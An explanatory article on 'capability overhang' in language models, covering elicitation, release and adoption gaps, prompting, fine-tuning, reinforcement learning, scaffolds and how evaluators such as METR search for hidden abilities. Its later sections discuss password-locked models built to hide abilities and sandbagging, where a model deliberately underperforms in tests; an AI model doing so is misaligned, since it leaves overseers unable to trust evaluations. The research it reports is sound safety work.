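# Capability overhang in language models and its political consequences

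## What is a capability overhang?

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI models could do and what people currently draw out of them, release or use. The term is used of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Developers don't program these models task by task, and nobody can list in advance everything a model will be able to do, so developers have to discover its abilities by testing it. An overhang can arise because developers miss an ability, withhold it or offer it only to some people, or because users haven't found a use for it.

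Writers use "capability overhang" for three different gaps, often without saying which they mean. Elicitation means drawing an ability out of a trained model, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a model could do with the best possible elicitation methods and what it can do with the methods known today. The release gap is the difference between what developers can do with their internal models and what outsiders can do with released ones. The adoption gap is the difference between what released models can do and what people, firms and states use them for.

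### How developers make a model, and how others reach it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else this way, but at this stage it only continues documents and does not reliably answer questions.

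Post-training is the further training that turns this "base" model into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers, or rewards answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) gives some reason to think that this can reduce ability on some tasks as well as add it. The paper compares base and post-trained models in 42 combinations of model and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), with 128 attempts at each task. After post-training, the models solved many tasks almost every time. But every combination also contained tasks that the base model solved at least once and the post-trained model never did. Large gains in the other direction, where only the post-trained model solved a task, appeared mainly among small models on two of the benchmarks. Failing 128 times does not prove that a model has permanently lost an ability,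 but the assistant's performance is still an imperfect guide to what its base model could do.

Prompting means choosing the text that goes into the model. A clearer instruction or a few worked examples can greatly change the result without changing the weights. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. For example, it might run code that the model writes and feed the error message back in. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, observed that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once they have them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites that observation and concludes that a statement about what a model can do that doesn't specify the methods used is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

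Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than to train it. Users can increase it by letting the model produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by asking the same question many times. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. That figure overstates the practical gain, because somebody still has to pick out the right answer. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) therefore measures the gain as the accuracy of answers that a separate scoring model picks from several attempts, minus the accuracy of a single answer. A poor scoring model will usually fail to pick a correct answer even when the attempts include one.

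Outsiders can use a model through an application programming interface (API) or, if it is an open-weight model, by downloading its weights, the parameters set during training. With an API, they send text to the developer's computers and receive text back. The developer keeps the weights and can filter requests, set limits and withdraw the service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Jack Clark described an early example of such modification in *Import AI 321*, a March 2023 issue of his newsletter. Researchers at Stanford took the weights of Meta's LLaMA and trained them further on examples they had generated with an OpenAI model, at a cost of about $600. In a blind comparison on one set of instructions, the resulting model won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times. The test was narrow, and Clark called the resemblance superficial,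 but the researchers could not have altered LLaMA's weights on their own machines with API access alone.

### From idle hardware to hidden abilities

"Overhang" originally had a different meaning in writing about AI. For that meaning, the *Computing Overhang* page on the forum LessWrong cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later explained the idea to general readers in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). In their scenario, computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find, so cheap computers are everywhere by the time someone finds them. People could then copy the new AI across that hardware until AIs outnumbered humans, and each copy might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave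 this as one of two reasons why control could pass suddenly from humans to machines. The other was that an AI might improve itself.

*Hardware overhang*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2018, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software arrives. If the software instead arrived while hardware was still expensive, the first powerful AI would be costly to run and would stay rare for a while.

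Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea part of a larger account of how fast AI might move from human level to far beyond it. The speed depends partly on what he called recalcitrance, a system's resistance to further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's session on the chapter, summarises why recalcitrance might be low. A project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and a capable AI could quickly read everything on the internet. One participant objected that developers were unlikely to leave such easy sources of improvement unused until AI reached human level. Another replied that weaker systems might be unable to use them at all, but conceded that this sudden change in ability would then need explaining. The objection has held up at least for reading, since developers trained their models on internet text from the start and the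 models' abilities came largely from that training.

The older term never had one agreed meaning. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a LessWrong post, reports that its author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so the claim is uninformative unless it specifies how good the methods are. The post recommends dropping the term or defining it every time.

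A capability overhang is untapped ability in a finished model or product. In the older idea of a hardware overhang, the untapped resource is computing power, because the computers exist but the software is missing. In both cases, the resource builds up while something needed to use it is missing, and may become available all at once when the missing piece arrives.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, applied the phrase "capability overhang" to language models in November 2022. He was responding to a list by the researcher Jason Wei of 137 "emergent" abilities, which small models lack almost entirely and which appear rather abruptly in larger ones. The list included arithmetic, word unscrambling, college medicine and Swahili proverbs. Clark (2022) pointed out in *Import AI 310* that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had tested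 for them. He asked about the abilities nobody had thought to test for, and concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think".

Wei's list of differences between small and large models indirectly supports Clark's conclusion about what lies undiscovered within a single model. If abilities turn up where nobody predicted them, then nobody knows where to look, and a search guided by expectation will probably miss some. This is a good reason to believe in an elicitation gap, but it doesn't indicate how large the gap is.

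Journalists took up the phrase within weeks to explain the astonishment at ChatGPT, and the meaning was already slipping, because much of what astonished the public was ability that earlier customers of OpenAI's API had been able to buy. In March 2023 Clark applied his own sense to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It performed better than its predecessor, accepted images and could take in much longer texts, and in Clark's judgement neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what this combination could do. He expected users to discover the more impressive applications together over the following months and years, and he noted that the full range of possible misuse was unknown for the same reason. (The same item argues that GPT-4 is a form of political power.)

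Clark also complained about abilities that were already known to the people who had access to them. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Clark described the future as "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups experiment with finished systems and hesitate to release them. This is the release gap, though he did not call it an overhang there.

### The phrase acquires a commercial sense

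At the end of 2025 OpenAI began to use the term differently, for the gap between frontier AI and its everyday use. Fidji Simo, the company's product head, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* of a plan "to address capability overhang" by making better products. She predicted that the leading AI company would be the one that turned research into things people find useful. Simo used "overhang" and "gap" interchangeably, and the company continued to do so. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* refers readers to a report under the title *Ending the Capability Gap*, but the report's cover has "Overhang".

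OpenAI published two different definitions of capability overhang in January 2026. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and "the value most people, businesses, and countries are actually capturing". *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it by use instead, as the difference between the tools' abilities and what a typical user does with them. Greater use does not always bring greater value. For example, a law firm might run every contract through a model and earn nothing extra because its competitors do the same and fees fall. *Ending the Capability Overhang* measures neither gap directly. It compares heavy ChatGPT users with typical ones by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working towards an answer. In a footnote, it calls this measure "an imperfect proxy" because it does not capture the upper limit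 of what the tools can do.

The new sense spread quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had found that "capability overhang" came up repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* grouped Simo's message with similar remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and summarized both as the claim that the models are more capable than the people using them.

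Clark described an ability whose extent nobody knew, including its makers, whereas OpenAI describes one that is largely known and on sale but that customers don't yet fully use. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* keeps a little of the older idea, since it also says that it takes a community of users to discover what new tools are good for. But its emphasis is on getting people to use what the models can already do, which is in the interest of a company that sells access to them. The older sense survives among people who work on safety. In the discussion around another LessWrong post, *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, one commenter writes of an "elicitation overhang". The commenter doubts that it has grown lately, but still thinks it plausible that a decent amount of effort could get considerably more help with biological weapons out of existing models.

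### Three gaps in one example

An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish the gaps. It involves one model and a list of 100 office and research tasks.

| What is counted | Tasks out of 100 | Distance to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model could do with methods that somebody finds later | 80 | 20 (elicitation gap) |
| Tasks the developer can get from it with the methods known at release | 60 | 15 (release gap) |
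| Tasks a customer can get from the public product | 45 | 25 (adoption gap) |
| Tasks that people actually give it | 20 | |

The overhang is 60 tasks, and no single measure would close it. Closing the 20-task elicitation gap requires research, including better tests, more patient prompting and scaffolds that nobody has built yet. The company cannot decide to sell those tasks because it does not know the model can do them. It could close the 15-task release gap itself by lifting a limit on inference compute, offering customers the tools that its own staff use, or finishing the safety work that holds a feature back. It could also decide that some of the 15 amount to help with breaking into computers, and deliberately withhold them. Closing the adoption gap requires training, better product design and changes in how offices organise their work. Even a perfect national programme of AI courses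 could raise use only from 20 tasks to 45.

Closing one gap can widen another. If the company released its full internal version to everyone tomorrow, the release gap would close, but use would still be at 20, so the adoption gap would grow from 25 to 40. If its researchers found the missing methods and kept them secret, the elicitation gap would close but the release gap would grow from 15 to 35.

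In real cases, developers often hold back an entire newer model, not just some features of the released one, and users sometimes find a method before the developer does, as Clark expected with GPT-4. Some of the four numbers are also harder to estimate than others. Usage records give some idea of the 20, and testing gives some idea of the 45 and, inside the company, of the 60. The 80 can be estimated only in hindsight, and even then only as a minimum, since somebody may find a better method later.

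People also dispute the figure of 45 tasks. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst quoted in Willison (2026), thinks OpenAI talks of a capability gap "to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that the company has not yet built something enough people want. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy at once, and that AI with the same abilities would too. Models have improved since Patel wrote, so his verdict may not hold for today's, but his objection also raises the question of what counts as a capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the relationship between benchmark performance and real-world performance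 as poorly understood. Suppose the product in the example passes 45 tasks in a test but manages only 25 of them in a real office, with vague instructions and missing files. The adoption gap is then 5 tasks instead of 25, because the other 20 were never available to customers.

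## How can a finished model gain new abilities?

A model's weights stop changing when its developer finishes training, but people can keep finding ways to get more out of it for years. They write better prompts, fine-tune it for a particular job, connect it to tools or give it more computing time. Each discovery narrows the elicitation gap.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should look beyond the model itself. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts improvements in a finished model's abilities by where they come from. Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model runs. Systems gain comes from adding things to the model for a particular use, such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds or narrow fine-tuning. Asset gain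 comes from combining the model with something its developers and testers did not have, such as classified data.

The three gains often occur together. For example, an agent that looks for security holes in software needs a scaffold to help it read code and a lot of inference compute to test many exploits. Goemans and colleagues exclude the standard post-training that developers do before release from the taxonomy, because they count it as part of making the model. It still matters for the elicitation gap, since it may also bring out abilities that a base model already has.

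### Better prompts

The easiest method is to write a better prompt. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the early evidence. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did better with solved examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. On other tests, the examples helped much less.

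Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, and a problem with many steps may need more than that. If the model writes the steps down, it can use each one as input for the next. This makes the output up to ten times as long, and the user pays for the extra tokens.

Small changes of wording also make a difference. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) tests instructions that tell a model to answer first and then add something. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reports an average accuracy of 32.6% when the model had to add a summary, 34.5% with a statement of confidence, and 35.9% with a justification of the answer. The proposed explanation is that a model already computes information for later tokens while it produces earlier ones, so the coming justification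 affects the answer. The differences are small, but finding them required trying the wordings, because nobody could have read them off the model's weights.

### Training a handful of numbers

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. If a tiny change to the weights produces a large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already, because a tiny change can't carry much new knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, tests how small the change can be by training only a few randomly chosen parameters of a pretrained model. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the difference in performance between the original model and a fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

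A hundred parameters at 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text, which is too little space to teach a model algebra. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task. It also held for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and when the researchers increased inference compute.

The result is easy to overstate. If a pretrained model answers 30% of questions correctly and the fully fine-tuned one 70%, recovering half of the gap means reaching 50%, and "up to half" describes the best cases. Some of the gap may come from how the model responds. A base model that can produce the answer but replies with another question scores zero, and a very small adjustment might fix that. The experiment also uses full fine-tuning as its upper reference point, so it can't detect abilities that full fine-tuning fails to bring out.

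*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, measures how much generalisable information a model picks up during training instead of counting parameters. When training draws out an ability the model already has, a few bits of information, often from a single example, can unlock a large part of the model's maximum performance. Teaching a new ability produces a different pattern, so researchers could use the measure to tell the two apart if it proves reliable.

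Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved a model without training it. They gave the same questions to two versions of a small model, one better at mathematics than the other, and recorded the internal numbers each computed while producing its output. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gave them a "direction" for mathematical reasoning. They translated this direction into the internal representation of a larger model and added it while that model was running. With Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, a direction from the 4-billion-parameter version raised the 14-billion-parameter base model's score on a mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary post-trained version of the larger model. The researchers found that the method's success depended on what the model had learned in pretraining, as one would expect if the method draws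 out an existing ability.

### Many attempts at the same question

Researchers measure the benefit of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 2% per attempt, 10 attempts give about 18% and 100 attempts give about 87%.

The formula applies to one question at a time, so applying it to an average can mislead. Suppose a model has a 4% chance on half the questions in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is 2%, but with 100 attempts per question it will solve only about 49% of the test, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

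Most people can't yet use an ability that succeeds 2% of the time, because somebody still has to pick out the right answers. Choosing the most common answer won't help if the correct one is that rare. Longer tasks are less likely to succeed. If a task has two steps that each succeed 2% of the time, both will succeed once in 2,500 attempts, unless somebody can check the first step before the model starts the second. Some attempts also can't be repeated, such as a reply to an angry customer.

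Generating many answers is more useful when they can be checked automatically. A programmer can run a thousand candidate programs against a set of tests, and an attacker can try a thousand exploits on a copy of the target system. Where no automatic check exists, a second model can sometimes judge the answers. In an early case that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to rate proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. They had the 6-billion-parameter version generate 100 solutions to each problem and selected the highest-rated one. This method outperformed a 175-billion-parameter version fine-tuned to answer directly, but it took about 200 times the smaller model's usual computation.

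The alternative is to let the model reason for longer in a single attempt. According to Goemans and colleagues, this did little for earlier models and became effective only after developers used reinforcement learning to train models for it, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Within limits, a user can make up for a weaker model by running it for longer.

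### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or draw them out?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make successful answers more likely. Many people believed that models discover new ways of reasoning during this process, much as game-playing programs have discovered new strategies.

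Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged this belief in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, mainly open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. (For programming and visual problems, the starting models already had some post-training.) The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

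In another experiment, they tracked a model during training. Its success rate on the first attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell. They think training makes the model favor approaches that have already earned rewards. The model becomes more reliable on many problems, but it loses rare approaches that were its only way of solving others.

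With so many attempts, the base models might have guessed the right numbers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest questions, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained valid reasoning. On a harder competition test, the same was true of five of the six clear cases. The pattern was also the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also found that the base model was likely to produce the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

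Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. Training after pretraining can therefore add abilities when a stronger model supplies the reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can also go beyond the base model. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. For base models from three families, the success rate rose both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts. This only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because the new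 reasoning came from the teacher, which is how they thought a model could gain it. The results of *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* also mostly support their view.

The dispute is partly about what it means to have an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, so they use numbers of attempts that a researcher could realistically run, such as 128 or 1,024. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts has the ability for the purpose of predicting what training could bring out, but it is too unreliable to help a customer.

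The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning on short mathematics and programming problems mostly makes existing abilities reliable. That may not hold for the largest models. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model, and they suggested that long interactions with an environment might produce new reasoning. Outsiders can't easily repeat their test on the leading commercial models, because the test requires the base model and companies usually sell only the finished one.

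### Tools and scaffolds

A tool can supply an ability that the weights lack. The review by Davidson and colleagues includes Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and a few other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Access to the translation system did not noticeably improve its translation.

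A scaffold is a program that organises a longer piece of work. It gives the model a goal, and the model proposes an action. The scaffold carries out the action, then prompts the model again with the result included. It may also store notes or have the model criticise its last attempt. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract reasoning, calls "refinement loops" the year's defining theme. In these loops, a program uses feedback to repeatedly improve a candidate solution to a single task, in some cases by calling a commercial model.

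An ability gained through a scaffold may not belong to the model itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) investigates this by training "student" models to do without a scaffold what a "teacher" model does with one. Students of the same size as the teacher never matched its performance. Larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a mathematical reason for the gap. Some search problems, such as finding whether a path connects two points in a network, probably need more sequential steps than a model can carry out in a short chain of thought, though this depends on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory. A scaffold can perform such a search by calling the model repeatedly, which adds computation that the model would not have done alone.

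Scaffolds can also raise a model's score by exploiting patterns in the test. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,900 questions that test reasoning about other people's beliefs. Together the scaffolds corrected 97% of the model's original errors. Some of the gain came from simple fixes, such as making the model answer in the right format. But the strongest scaffolds differed from the rest mainly in that they encoded the benchmark's patterns in program code. Such a scaffold might be useless if the same kind of question were asked in a different form.

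### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, each obtained with a different harness. The scores were on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

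In July, OpenAI had pointed out that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI tried keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion of old moves with "compaction", which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

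ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under both arrangements. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table gives the score and the run's cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at four of the six settings for how much the model reasons.

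| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The two published figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores differ by about 36 points. The weights are the same, so the difference comes from how the harness manages the model's memory. Anyone who saw only the Standard results would have badly underestimated what Astra could do in these games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

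Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% date from the same day but come from different harnesses, so the jump between them isn't progress over time. The model still mattered, because in the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7% and Sol only 7.8%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9% as the model's result. Many people then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes up the two harnesses, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so.

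OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product, so the 36 points represent performance that the company already knew how to get but a neutral test had missed. OpenAI benefits from the more favourable harness. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to test every company's models the same way, and now reports both results. It also warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

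### Restricted data and equipment

Asset gain is the hardest of the three to measure, because the people who could measure it are usually not allowed to publish. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a government might combine a model with undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on non-public pathogens or a realistic cyber training ground. A developer without access to these assets can't test what the model would do with them.

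Equipment in ordinary laboratories has already extended what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which several copies of GPT-4 planned chemical experiments and controlled a liquid-handling robot. The system synthesised several substances. Given a single request to make ibuprofen, it could search for a procedure and write the robot's code.

There is much less evidence about restricted data. Goemans and colleagues cite the review by Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The closest match in that review is Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Those papers were not secret, and Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates for Minerva implausibly high. The thousandfold figure is therefore weak evidence that secret data is valuable, though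 it may well be.

### What an enhancement is worth in training compute

A calculator and a better prompt raise scores on different tests, so it is hard to say which matters more. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as an enhancement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would.

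They used published results and ran no experiments. Usually they looked for a small model that used an enhancement and beat a larger model that didn't, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a minimum estimate of the gain. For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on some mathematics tests by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so the gain was roughly the ratio of their sizes, about 9. Some of their other estimates follow.

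| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original compute | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
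| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The work is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues list reasons why the figures may be too high. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does best. Where extra training compute barely helps, any other improvement looks enormous, and one calculation for Minerva gave a gain of 1,200,000. For chain-of-thought prompting, they found smaller gains when they used data from more recent models. They also expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so multiplying the figures together would probably overstate the combined gain.

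Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same unit in 2025 to the step from ordinary to reasoning models. The research institute fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for earlier OpenAI models, then used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much compute to match o1 on a set of science questions. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Training the model to reason and letting it reason for longer contributed about equally. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

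*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better methods and larger pretraining runs are together equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold each year, and that post-training enhancements raise this to more than thirtyfold. This implies that post-training enhancements contribute a factor of about three a year, but that single figure doesn't show how unevenly the gains are spread across tasks.

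The base model still limits what any of these methods can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known scaffolds used models at or near the frontier. Larger models often benefit more from the same enhancement. The smallest versions of Toolformer, for instance, struggled to learn to use their tools. A scaffold that barely helps one model may therefore help its successor a great deal.

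## How much untapped ability do current models have?

Nobody knows how much untapped ability current models have, because a test score is only a lower bound on what a model could do. If a model passes a test, it can do the task, provided it didn't cheat or remember the answer. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the prompt, scaffold or training that would bring it out.

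Repeating a test removes only some of the doubt about whether a model can do a task. If the model fails all of 100 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than about 3% of the time. But that estimate applies only to the prompt, tools and budget the tester used, and someone with a better prompt may succeed on the first try.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, so it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. A capability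 is hidden from developers or auditors who don't know which prompt brings it out.

This definition leaves out anything a model could do only after fine-tuning or with tools, so it covers just part of the elicitation gap. Testers can't fully measure even that part, because nobody can try every prompt. Some early models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which a tester who gave a different introduction would have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues also worry about deliberate concealment. A company might hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a model might deliberately underperform during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

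### How testers search for missing abilities

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spends part of each evaluation looking for better ways to run the model. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success and finds where it crosses 50%.

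METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff evaluate a model. They first try it on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold, which may be the developer's own, and fix failures that come from the setup rather than the model. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Keeping this set separate helps them avoid scaffolds that merely exploit patterns in the test. Finally, they check whether the model had enough tokens to finish and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

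When METR evaluated GPT-5, it allowed for later improvements by also considering further incremental development of similar models. It found that such development was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models operating beyond human control. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. Allowing for further development also covers methods discovered after the test, but only if they add no more ability than METR assumed that development would.

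### Testing the search on models with a known secret

Testers normally can't tell how much of a model's ability they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a hidden ability of known size. They trained each "password-locked" model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They tried to recover the strong performance without the password, mostly in models of about 7 billion parameters.

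Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others. More surprisingly, training on one locked subject could unlock another with a different password.

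Poor examples were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from an older, weaker model, it outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its full ability, however many examples they used. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 safety tests of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with examples from an earlier Claude.

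Reinforcement learning without good examples recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at the subject that training found few correct answers to reward.

Natural hidden abilities may be harder to find than these artificial ones. A password is a simple switch, whereas a real model's performance might depend on context in complicated ways. The researchers had also recently trained the strong behaviour into the models, which may have made it easier to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the beginning of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock.

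The method is least reliable for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can supply good examples. If nobody can grade the answers either, reinforcement learning won't help.

### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the company Conjecture, argued on LessWrong that current models have a lot of untapped ability and that safety policies ignore it. Companies must divide their effort between studying existing models and building new ones, and he thinks competition pushes them towards building. Most of what people now know about GPT-3's abilities was unknown when OpenAI released it. If companies keep replacing models before anyone has explored them fully, untapped abilities accumulate.

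Many safety policies set a threshold for dangerous ability and require stronger precautions once tests show a model has reached it. If Alfour is right, a model could be well past the threshold before any test detects this. He adds that people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they didn't exist. Studying the problem is also awkward, because a method that draws more ability out of an old model will probably do the same for a new one.

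Alfour's post describes a plausible cause of the overhang but does not measure its size or name a specific missed ability. One commenter challenged him to name something useful that current models could do but nobody was getting them to do. Alfour replied that in three years people will know much more about using today's models, just as they now know more than they did three years ago, so one person's failure to think of an example is little evidence that none exists.

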